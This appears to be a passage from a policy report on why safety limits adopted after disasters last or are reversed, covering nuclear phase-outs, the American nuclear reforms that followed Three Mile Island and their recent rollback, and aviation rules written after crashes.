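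Even France adopted a limit after Fukushima. A law of August 2015 capped nuclear capacity at its existing level and set a target of cutting the nuclear share of electricity to 50%. To help meet the target, the government closed two working reactors at Fessenheim in 2020. Parliament removed the cap and the target in June 2023. Flamanville 3, a reactor begun in 2007, joined the grid in December 2024, and the government plans at least six more.

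### How long the limits lasted

Each duration in the table runs from a limit's adoption until a legislature or voters lifted it, or until November 2026 if it is still in force. Taiwan's runs until the 2025 law, because the government kept closing reactors after the deadline for closing them was repealed.

| Limit | Adopted | Ended | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, phase-out and ban on new reactors | June 1980 | June 2010 | 30 |
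| Italy, after the first referendum | November 1987 | July 2009 | 22 |
| Switzerland, moratorium | September 1990 | September 2000 | 10 |
| Germany, ban on new reactors | April 2002 | In force | 25 so far |
| Germany, first closure schedule | April 2002 | December 2010 | 9 |
| Belgium, phase-out | January 2003 | May 2025 | 22 |
| Italy, after the second referendum | June 2011 | September 2026 | 15 |
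| Germany, second closure schedule | August 2011 | In force; last closures 2023 | 15 so far |
| Japan, age limit | June 2012 | Relaxed May 2023 | 11 |
| France, cap on capacity | August 2015 | June 2023 | 8 |
| Taiwan, phase-out | January 2017 | May 2025 | 8 |
| Switzerland, ban on new reactors | January 2018 | In force | 9 so far |

The nine limits that have ended lasted between 8 and 30 years, with a median of 11. That median is biased downwards because it leaves out the three limits still in force. Including them, using the survival analysis that Ragusa applied to American laws, raises the median to about 15 years. Five of the nine ended between 8 and 11 years after adoption, close to the ten-year point at which American laws faced the highest risk of repeal. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence, and Swiss voters had set their moratorium at ten years when they adopted it.

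None of these countries has yet completed a reactor begun after it lifted its limit, although Sweden has had more than 15 years to do so. Swedish utilities had little interest in building for most of that time, however, so the absence of new reactors is weak evidence of continuing restraint. Lifting limits had the quickest effects in Belgium and Japan, where the changes applied to existing reactors.

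Austria has restricted nuclear power for longer than any country in the table, and no major accident prompted it to do so. In November 1978, four months before Three Mile Island, 50.5% of voters rejected the opening of a finished plant at Zwentendorf. Parliament banned nuclear power a month later and added the ban to the constitution in 1999. The ban is still in force after 48 years. Freitas-Groff found that narrow results like this one could settle a policy for decades, and Austria's case suggests that a limit can last even if no disaster prompted it.

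### Why did governments reverse the limits?

Governments most often cite high energy prices to explain why they reversed limits on reactors. Italy's government linked its law to a surge in prices caused by conflicts in the Middle East. In Taiwan, business groups called for a faster restart after the state utility's gas costs had risen more than NT$70 billion ($2.15 billion) above prewar levels by the end of August 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*). High prices strengthened the case for reversal but did not decide the result. Sweden, Italy and Germany had all loosened their limits by 2010, long before the energy crisis of 2022, and Germany closed its last reactors soon after that crisis.

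Climate policy explains even less of the difference between countries. It gave parties that already favoured nuclear power a new argument, which the Swiss and Italian governments have used. German and Swiss Greens also wanted to cut emissions, but preferred to do it with wind and solar power.

Growing demand for electricity is a more recent pressure. In Taiwan it comes from chip factories and data centres, and Italy's government expects demand to rise because of electric heating, electric transport and data centres. This growth could matter a great deal over the next decade, but demand in much of Europe was flat or falling when Belgium, France and Germany made their decisions.

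The dates when limits were loosened match changes in political control most closely. Centre-right governments loosened them in Sweden, Italy and Germany in 2009 and 2010. In Sweden and Italy, these governments had replaced centre-left ones. In Germany, Merkel had stayed in office but changed coalition partners, from the Social Democrats to the Free Democrats, who favoured longer reactor lives. Belgium repealed its law three months after a new coalition took office, and Taiwan changed its law after the opposition won a majority in the legislature. In Switzerland, the same parties have shared the government throughout, but Brussels Signal's *Switzerland wants to overturn ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) attributes the upper house's vote in March to a change of position by the Centre Party.

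Governments change often, so nearly any reversal will eventually follow a change of government, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the change caused it. Most of the reversals came from parties that had long supported nuclear power, which is stronger evidence and matches Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that Congress repeals laws when opponents of those laws gain control. Taiwan's later restart plan is an exception. The party that closed the reactors is now preparing to reopen one plant, and the opposition wants the president to apologise for the closures, according to Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026). A new government may also not be enough for a reversal. In Germany, Merz needs the Social Democrats for his majority, and they do not want to revisit the issue.

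### Chernobyl produced treaties and Fukushima did not

In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, governments opened two treaties for signature. The Convention on Early Notification requires a country to warn others about an accident that could spread significant radiation across borders, and the Convention on Assistance sets out how countries can request and provide help. Both are still in force, but neither limits the building of reactors.

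The Option Space attributes the speed largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body for nuclear cooperation. The Soviet Union was already a member, both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts, and its staff could draft treaties. Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree on where to negotiate. The agency had also published guidelines on notification and assistance in 1984 and 1985, which meant much of the content was ready.

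The IAEA still existed in 2011, but Fukushima led only to a non-binding action plan. An existing institution may have been necessary for quick treaties, but it was clearly not sufficient. The two accidents also exposed different problems. In 1986, fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden before Moscow admitted the accident. The obvious remedy was a duty to warn the neighbours, which requires almost nothing of a government until it has an accident. Fukushima's worst contamination stayed mostly within Japan, and the accident exposed weaknesses in the plants themselves, which are expensive to upgrade. Switzerland proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to cover such upgrades at existing reactors. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in February 2015 the member countries settled for a non-binding declaration.

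## Why did American nuclear safety reforms survive after Three Mile Island?

The Three Mile Island accident led to new requirements for running American reactors, and most stayed in force for more than 45 years. They needed little help from Congress because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, already had the power to tighten its rules. Reactor operators also set up their own inspection body, because an accident at one plant could ruin all of them. Since 2025, however, the NRC has been rewriting its rules on the orders of a president who wants far more reactors.

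### The Kemeny Commission blamed people more than equipment

Early on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island lost the water supply to its steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

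President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. *Attitudes and Practices*, part of the report the commission published that October, concluded that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Witnesses kept using the word "mindset". Safety analysts had assumed that operators could only help in an emergency, so leaving them out of the calculations seemed cautious.

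The industry had also missed a warning. A relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. The manufacturer and the NRC both knew about the incident, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. The commission thought such failures made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable", as quoted in Physics Today.

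The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* also criticised the NRC for being so preoccupied with licensing that it neglected overall safety. If a problem affected many plants, the NRC labelled it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed eight investigations and reached a similar conclusion. Its report, *Three Mile Island*, said the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

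### What the NRC changed

Official studies of the accident made more than a thousand recommendations, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turned into a plan of about 175 actions. The agency required better training and harder exams for operators, and later required simulators that reproduced the controls of their own plant. Owners had to review the layout of their control rooms, add a display of the most important safety readings, and show operators whether relief valves were actually open or closed. The NRC had already begun stationing permanent inspectors at some plants, and it now extended this to all of them.

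A 1980 rule made operating licences depend on emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a plant. The rule soon affected a finished reactor at Shoreham, on Long Island, because the local government refused to take part in an evacuation plan. In 1987 the NRC loosened the rule so it could accept a company's own plan in such cases. Shoreham got its licence, but its owner had already agreed to close the plant, which never entered commercial service.

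### Why one company's accident threatens the others

In December 1979 nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and check each other's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that they cooperated because an accident at one company's plant could hurt the others, however well they ran their own reactors.

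Three Mile Island had just shown nuclear companies that an accident at one plant could hurt the owners of others. The NRC temporarily closed the other reactors from the same manufacturer, and it kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut until 1985. The companies also share the cost of damage under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. A large accident at one plant can now cost the owners of every other plant about $160 million per reactor.

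The industry was also unusually easy to organise. It had only a few dozen companies, each with a lot of money at stake, and Olson expected groups like this to act together. Most of the companies were regional monopolies, so they could help one another run reactors without helping a competitor.

### How INPO puts pressure on a company

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of around 20 people, some of them on loan from other companies, spends about two weeks there watching operators and maintenance crews at work. They compare what they see with INPO's standards, which are often stricter than the law requires, and list the weaknesses that the plant must correct. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

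The public does not see the rating, but INPO presents the results to the company's chief executive. Rees, who conducted more than 100 interviews, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives how all their plants had scored. Plant managers might ask for repair money for years without success, but a chief executive whose peers have just seen his plants score badly has a strong reason to provide it.

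A poor rating can also cost money. Most owners insure their plants with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a company they own together, so one careless member raises costs for the rest. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, considers the ratings when setting premiums, and sends its own evaluators. According to a presentation on the insurer (McArdle 2020), the aim is for every insured plant to present roughly the same risk.

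The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a reactor, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. NRC inspectors can read INPO's evaluations at the plant, and the agency accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes. The NRC also requires owners to carry property insurance, and a company expelled from INPO would risk losing that insurance and then its licence.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

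INPO's first major test was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the company had done little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's first recovery plans mostly blamed plant staff. INPO's president, Zack Pate, blamed senior management in a scathing letter to the company in January 1988. Within months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had retired early. The reactors restarted in 1989.

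INPO helped remove executives whom a regulator would have found hard to reach, and Rees treats the case as proof of INPO's strength. But INPO's private criticism had failed for years, and it succeeded only after the plant was shut and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it.

Both INPO and the NRC failed to stop years of corrosion at Davis-Besse, the plant that had provided the missed warning in 1977. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had gone through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. NRC staff had wanted the reactor shut for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

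The NRC had considered Davis-Besse a well-run plant, and the plant's safety indicators looked good. Peer pressure works only if the evaluators notice a problem, and people who share an industry's assumptions may overlook the same problems.

INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), has less power to enforce its advice. It was founded in May 1989, according to INPO's *Member Services*, after Chernobyl had shown that an accident in one country can harm nuclear operators in others. WANO sends teams of experts to members' plants, but it has no single regulator to back it and no insurer like NEIL. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member. After the 2011 accident, WANO decided to review plants more often.

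### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times, usually because something had gone wrong. By 2000 a typical reactor had no such shutdowns in a year. The NRC's count of significant safety events fell from about 0.9 per reactor in 1989 to less than 0.1 a decade later. The average radiation dose to a plant's workforce fell by more than 80% between 1980 and the mid-2000s.

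INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. It began work as the NRC was tightening its rules, and every American operator joined, so there are no similar plants without INPO for comparison. Many reactors were also new in the 1980s, and new reactors shut down more often while their operators learn to run them. Even INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the companies' own staff in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

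Whatever caused American reactors to become more reliable, the improvement gave owners a reason to keep the reforms. The reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced more than 90% in recent years. A large reactor that stops for one day loses about 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth nearly $1 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. Much of the work that prevents accidents also prevents these losses, so companies would want to keep some of it even without a regulator.

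### The case against secrecy and self-regulation

Critics have long argued that the industry controls its regulator. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, collects evidence for this view. Its title comes from an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. The report also quotes a commissioner who accused his colleagues in 1985 of hostility to their own regulatory mission and cited an estimate of a 50–50 chance of another severe accident within 20 years. No such accident followed in the United States, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, since it implied an equal chance of no accident.

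INPO's confidentiality makes the charge hard to test. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued in the 1980s for INPO reports that the NRC held, and lost on appeal in 1992. The industry argues that staff will admit mistakes to visiting colleagues only if the admissions stay private. This is plausible, and the public does not depend entirely on INPO, because the NRC publishes most of its own safety inspection reports. But the case for secrecy is weaker when the NRC inspects less.

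Courts have sometimes stopped the NRC from relying on INPO too much. In 1990 an appeals court ruled that the agency could not meet its legal duty to regulate training just by endorsing INPO's programme. The NRC adopted a binding rule in 1993, though it still accepts INPO's accreditation as a way to comply.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

Both parties in Congress were the first to press for loosening the reforms. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, they told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to review its inspections. In May 2025 President Donald Trump went much further, using Executive Order 14300 to order a "wholesale revision" of the agency's rules within 18 months. According to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order also set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and 18-month deadlines for decisions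 on new reactors.

The clearest loss so far is in routine inspections. These took about 2,165 hours a year at each site in 2000, according to a commissioner's vote published by the NRC (2026). In March 2026 the commissioners approved changes that, together with other cuts, reduce the hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Nilsen (2026) reported for CNN, in *Trump has undermined the agency*, that an internal proposal had recommended the deepest cut, 56%, for inspections of emergency preparedness.

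The NRC argues that plants have improved since 2000 and that many inspections find little. Davis-Besse is a reason for caution, because its indicators were good while its reactor was badly corroded. Inspections may also find little because owners prepare for them. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed, though the employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident.

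The commissioners kept a team inspection that checks whether owners find and fix their own problems, which Davis-Besse's owner failed to do. But the team will shrink from four people to two and cover one area instead of four, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*.

Most of the other changes were still proposals in late 2026. In July the NRC proposed revising its rules on emergency planning and plant siting, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In September it proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, one of the items listed in Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). The order's deadline was 23 November, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) projected both final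 rules for early 2027.

| Reform after 1979 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Two at each plant, with fewer routine inspections |
| Routine inspections | Hours cut by 38% |
| Emergency planning | Changes proposed; final rule expected in February 2027 |
| Operator licensing | Changes proposed; final rule expected in March 2027 |
| Safety advisers' right to recommend rules | Repeal published; due to take effect in February 2027 |
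| INPO | Every operator still a member |

The Kemeny Commission wanted the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to be able to start rulemaking on safety problems common to many plants. The NRC gave the committee only the right to recommend a rule and receive a reply within 90 days. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), a rule published on 17 November repeals that right unless significant objections arrive within a month.

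The NRC's legal duty to protect public safety has limited the overhaul. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reported that when the agency looked for rules it could let expire, it found that it needed most of them to carry out that duty. But the agency also needs staff to enforce those rules. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that the NRC had lost its most experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

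The NRC has also become less independent. The White House budget office now reviews reactor safety rules, which the NRC used to decide for itself. Nilsen quotes Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the agency, who thinks the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator and compares the danger with the collusion between officials and the plant's owner before Fukushima.

### What the industry wants to keep

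Plant owners have stayed in INPO while asking the NRC for less oversight. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member, according to INPO. In 2019, long before Trump's order, NRC staff proposed fewer inspections after considering recommendations from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, according to The Calvert Recorder's *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered*. When Trump signed the order, Joe Dominguez, the head of the largest nuclear operator, complained of wasting time on "silly questions" from regulators, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

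Some supporters of nuclear power want firmer limits on the overhaul. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a research group funded mainly by charities, backs faster licensing but has asked the NRC to add safeguards and publish commissioners' votes. In *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the group's president argues that durable rules give companies certainty and reassure the public. A company planning a reactor that will run for 60 years has reason to fear rules that the next U.S. president might reverse.

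Shared fate gives the companies a strong reason to keep watching each other, but it does not require them to defend every NRC inspection. If inspectors visit less often, INPO has to do more of the oversight. But Peach Bottom's management changed only after the NRC closed the plant, so a weaker NRC could also make INPO's warnings easier to ignore.

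## Why are aviation safety rules seldom repealed?

American legislators have rarely repealed a safety rule adopted after an air crash. The pattern goes back at least to 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and all 128 people aboard died. Two years later Congress created the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which still licenses pilots, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. Nearly all its rules set conditions for flying, so airlines have grown enormously while obeying them. But adopting a rule is much harder than keeping it, and some lasting rules have large exemptions.

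### From a crash to a rule

Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets out how countries investigate a crash. The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may take part. The only purpose is to prevent another accident, so investigators do not assign blame. This makes it easier for pilots and engineers to admit mistakes.

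In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Congress made it independent of the transportation department in 1975 so that it could criticise the FAA freely. Airlines, manufacturers and unions lend experts to its investigations, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. The NTSB cannot make rules, but it sends recommendations to the department, which must answer within 90 days and may refuse them.

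The NTSB reports that about four in five of its closed recommendations, across all kinds of transport, received an acceptable response. That rate is high, but it counts a revised training leaflet the same as new equipment for every airliner.

If the FAA agrees with a recommendation, it can order urgent repairs to one type of aircraft within days. A general rule takes much longer, because the agency has to publish a draft, consider comments and estimate the costs and benefits. In 2001 the GAO found that the FAA's significant rules took a median of about two and a half years from formal start to publication, and that about a fifth took ten years or more.

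Flying has meanwhile become far safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts all contributed, so rules written after crashes explain only part of the improvement. Nor does a good record explain why rules last, since it can also be used to justify less oversight, as when the NRC cited the improved record of American reactors to justify fewer inspections.

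### Four explanations

Each of the usual explanations for the persistence of aviation rules implies that some rules should last better than others.

- **Shared risk.** Pilots die in the same crashes as their passengers, and they have a strong union. This should protect any rule that keeps crews alive, whether they carry people or parcels.
- **Sunk costs.** Once airlines have bought equipment and changed their training, repeal saves them little. Rules about equipment should therefore last better than rules whose costs recur every year.
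- **International standards.** An airliner has to satisfy regulators in many countries, so a manufacturer gains little if only one of them relaxes. This should not help a rule that exists in only one country.
- **Bereaved families.** Many rules have an identifiable crash behind them, and relatives can tell a legislator exactly whom a rule was meant to save. Rules that followed near misses should be weaker.

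### The pilot-hours rule has lasted without clear evidence that it works

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, slowed until its wings were close to losing lift. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) reports that the pilots did not notice the falling speed and then responded wrongly to the warning. The crash killed all 49 people aboard and one on the ground.

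In August 2010 Congress required all airline pilots to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Captains already needed one, but regional airlines commonly hired first officers with as few as 250 hours, according to the Air Line Pilots Association, or ALPA (2026), the main pilots' union. Congress set the requirement to take effect in August 2013, whether or not the FAA had written a rule by then. The FAA published its rule that July, almost a year late.

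The Colgan crash was an odd basis for a 1,500-hour requirement, because both pilots had already flown more than that. The first officer had 2,244 hours, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, though she had fewer than 1,500 when Colgan hired her 13 months before the crash.

The FAA estimated that the certificate requirement would cost $6.4 billion and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" under its benefits. It then used its discretion to let military pilots and graduates of aviation degrees qualify with fewer hours, which cut the cost by $2.3 billion. The FAA expected $577 million in benefits from other parts of the rule, which required more training in areas such as stalls, icing and teamwork. If the FAA had proposed the hours requirement on its own initiative, these figures would probably have prevented its adoption.

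Supporters of the rule point to the safety record since 2013. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that commercial aviation deaths had fallen by over 99% compared with the two decades before the rule. The figure appears to leave out the Washington collision of January 2025, in which 67 people died. The improvement had also begun before the rule, since no American passenger airliner had a fatal crash in the four and a half years between the Colgan accident and the rule.

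Critics have better evidence, but it is not conclusive. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the rule, quotes FAA accident investigators as finding "little relationship" between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents. In one accident study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, only 17% of the first officers had 1,500 hours or fewer, but that figure means little unless we know what share of all first officers had so few hours. Airline training records also suggest that recruits with fewer hours often needed less extra training, perhaps because many came straight from good aviation colleges.

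The Air Current, a trade publication, doubts that anyone will ever settle the question, because pilots' experience varies so much. It suggests that the rule may have helped indirectly by giving pilots more power to resist commercial pressure. A rule that makes pilots scarce also helps them negotiate better pay, so the union has a reason to defend it regardless of its effect on safety.

Airlines have tried repeatedly to loosen the rule. Bryan Bedford, then head of the regional airline Republic Airways, asked for lower requirements for captains in 2014, according to a letter from Senator Chuck Schumer. In 2022 Republic asked to hire graduates of its own academy with 750 hours. The FAA found that this would not be equally safe and refused, according to *Duckworth Announces Opposition to Bryan Bedford’s Nomination to be FAA Administrator*, from Senator Duckworth's office.

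Congress came closer to changing the rule in 2023, when a House bill would have let pilots complete 250 of the required hours in simulators. Halldale's *1st Hurdle Jumped for FAA Reauthorization* reported that Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, persuaded the House to remove the provision. The final 2024 act kept the rule and passed the House 387 to 26, according to Chautauqua Today, a local news site near where the plane crashed.

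In 2025 President Trump chose Bedford to run the FAA. Bedford would not promise the Senate committee that he would keep the full 1,500 hours. The Families of Flight 3407's *Express concern about his past attempt to weaken the pilot qualifications standard* (2025) shows that relatives were still watching closely 16 years after the crash. The Senate confirmed Bedford by 53 votes to 43.

Bedford could weaken the rule without a new law. The 2010 act lets the FAA's head count academic courses towards the 1,500 hours if he decides they improve safety more than the flying they replace, and Schumer warned that Bedford would use this power. Congress gave him another way to do so in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization*, that year's act required the FAA to set up an enhanced training programme to streamline first officers'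 qualification.

The rule was still in force in February 2026, according to ALPA. In October the FAA tightened a related standard by revoking exemptions that let one pilot fly Cessna Citation business jets, though Bedford agreed to keep discussing the matter, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). The regional airlines' association has been seeking bigger student loans for trainee pilots, according to CAPA's *Regional Airline Association CEO* (2026). Bigger loans would ease a shortage of pilots without changing the rule.

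Organised families and a union with its own reasons to help them are much better explanations for why this rule lasted than sunk costs or international standards. Sunk costs cannot explain it because the rule's cost recurs with every new pilot, and international standards cannot because European airlines can hire first officers with around 200 hours.

### Congress wrote the 737 MAX law and then granted an exemption

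Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots had received little information about the software, and FAA staff had not fully understood it. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work under authority the FAA had delegated.

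China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did. In December 2020, a month after the FAA let it fly again, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and required the FAA to approve each employee who would certify aircraft on its behalf. From 27 December 2022, it also barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots what has gone wrong and which problem to deal with first.

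Neither of Boeing's two unfinished MAX models, the 7 and the 10, had such a system. The company argued that pilots who switched between MAX models would be safer if all the cockpits worked alike, and its chief executive said it might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of the victims opposed any extension. Congress exempted both models in late December 2022.

In return, Congress required two safety improvements on every MAX, including those already flying. The first, which European regulators had already demanded, was an additional source of the data that the faulty sensors had supplied. The second let pilots silence a false stall warning. The compromise may have made the fleet safer than enforcing the original deadline would have, since the deadline did nothing for older aircraft. But it showed that a manufacturer with thousands of jobs at stake could obtain an exemption, even when families with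 a strong moral claim objected.

The FAA has alternately reduced and expanded the work it delegates to Boeing. In 2019 the agency took over the final check that each new MAX must pass before entering service. In questions to Bedford, Cantwell wrote that FAA officials were trying to return final inspections to Boeing in August 2023, the same month that a defective fuselage was on its way to the company. In January 2024 a panel blew out in flight from the aircraft built with that fuselage. Nobody died, but the FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month and sent in more inspectors.

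By September 2025 the FAA was confident enough to let Boeing issue the final certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks, with the agency issuing them in the other weeks. In October it raised the production cap to 42 a month. These decisions did not reverse the 2020 law, because the FAA had taken over the checks and imposed the cap under its older powers. But they show how easily the strictest oversight can end, since the FAA could relax it without a vote in Congress once it judged that Boeing had improved.

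### The fight over location equipment after the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal rules require aircraft in crowded airspace to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their location, but do not require ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and shows pilots nearby traffic. The jet lacked ADS-B In, and the helicopter was flying with its ADS-B Out switched off.

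The helicopter's crew had used an FAA exemption that let the military turn off ADS-B Out for security reasons, though not routinely. According to Cantwell, the Army used it routinely on flights around the capital. She also cited more than 15,000 occasions in the previous three years when aircraft had come close to each other near the airport. These warnings led to little change as long as no one died, which supports the idea that safety rules are adopted only after a crash.

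The NTSB recommended in 2008 that the FAA require ADS-B In, as Cantwell reminded Bedford in her questions for the Senate Commerce Committee, but the FAA still has not done so. It has changed procedures more quickly. WTOP News' *‘No more see and avoid’* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the FAA stopped controllers near about 500 busy airports and other busy areas from relying on pilots to spot helicopters and airplanes by eye. That change took 14 months and required no new equipment.

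Congress has been slower to act on the equipment. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the ROTOR Act in July 2025, with Cantwell as a co-sponsor, according to Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*. It would have required ADS-B In and narrowed the military's exemption. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025. The Pentagon first supported the bill, then withdrew its support just before the House vote in February 2026, citing costs and security risks. The bill needed two-thirds of the votes under the fast-track procedure and fell one short, 264 to 133, according to AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*.

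Besides the Pentagon, the bill's opponents included Representative Sam Graves, who argued that it addressed too few of the NTSB's 50 recommendations and tied airlines to one technology. His own bill, the ALERT Act, also covered helicopter routes and controller training, and the House passed it by 396 to 10 in April. It gave the military until 2031 to install collision-prevention equipment and exempted fighters, bombers and drones.

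The families thought the broader bill, the ALERT Act, would be easier to evade. In CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, they warned that some of the technology was not ready to install, so companies would ask for waivers and Congress would be pressed to delay. What happened to the MAX deadline makes that fear reasonable. The NTSB also criticised the bill at first, but after amendments it accepted that the bill would address its recommendations if agencies completed the work.

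An Army investigation in October added pressure by finding "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management" (Roll Call, *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks*, 2026). On 17 November, nearly 22 months after the collision, Cruz and Cantwell announced a deal to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft, at an event organised by the families. Cruz hoped that Congress would pass it by the end of the year, but negotiators still had to settle the rules for military aircraft (Funk, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026). Those rules are the part of the bill that deals most directly with the helicopter.

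### Rules that came late, left people out or never came

The eighteen-year wait for ADS-B In is not the only long delay. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the FAA took until 2008 to require systems that make the vapour in such tanks less likely to ignite.

The Colgan crash also led Congress to order the FAA in 2010 to write new rules on pilot fatigue. The agency tightened limits on working hours for passenger pilots but exempted cargo pilots, because it calculated that including them would cost more than it saved. In August 2013 a UPS cargo jet crashed near Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The NTSB found that fatigue had contributed, but the exemption remains.

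The fatigue rules do not cover cargo pilots, even though they get just as tired as passenger pilots, fly in the same skies, and have unions and a fatal crash to point to. Shared risk is therefore not enough to secure coverage. Cargo flights don't carry passengers, so a crash usually kills only a few people. A calculation based on lives saved gives less weight to preventing such a crash, and there are fewer bereaved relatives to lobby Congress.

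The FAA has rejected other recommendations outright. The NTSB has long wanted children under two to have their own seats and restraints instead of sitting on a parent's lap. The FAA replies that some families would drive to avoid buying another ticket, and that more children would die on the roads. A rule that followed the NTSB's advice might well have increased deaths overall. The NTSB has also recommended video recorders in cockpits since 2000. Pilots' unions, including the one that protects the 1,500-hour rule, have helped to block them because they consider them an invasion of privacy.

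### Does "rarely reversed" survive?

Aviation safety rules are seldom reversed, if "reversed" means formally repealed. The 1,500-hour rule has lasted, and so has most of the 737 MAX law, though with an exemption for the two models it would have affected first. The rules on location equipment are too recent to judge. But the rarity of repeal is a poor measure of how strictly governments regulate aviation, because it counts only rules that passed. Expensive proposals often fail the FAA's cost-benefit review or spend years in it, so airlines have already accepted much of what is adopted. The 1,500-hour rule is the best evidence that this filtering is only part of the explanation, since Congress bypassed the review and the rule has still lasted.

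Regulators do sometimes relax restrictions when the technology improves. From 1953, American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. As jet engines became more reliable, the FAA extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 for airlines that met stricter maintenance standards. Twin-engine jets now fly most routes across the Atlantic.

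International standards have helped to loosen rules as well as preserve them. The United States required airline pilots to retire at 60 from 1959 until 2007, when Congress raised the age to 65, a year after the international limit had risen. In 2024 some legislators wanted to raise it to 67 for domestic flights, but Congress left it at 65, which is still the limit for international flights.

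## Why are bank rules loosened between financial crises?

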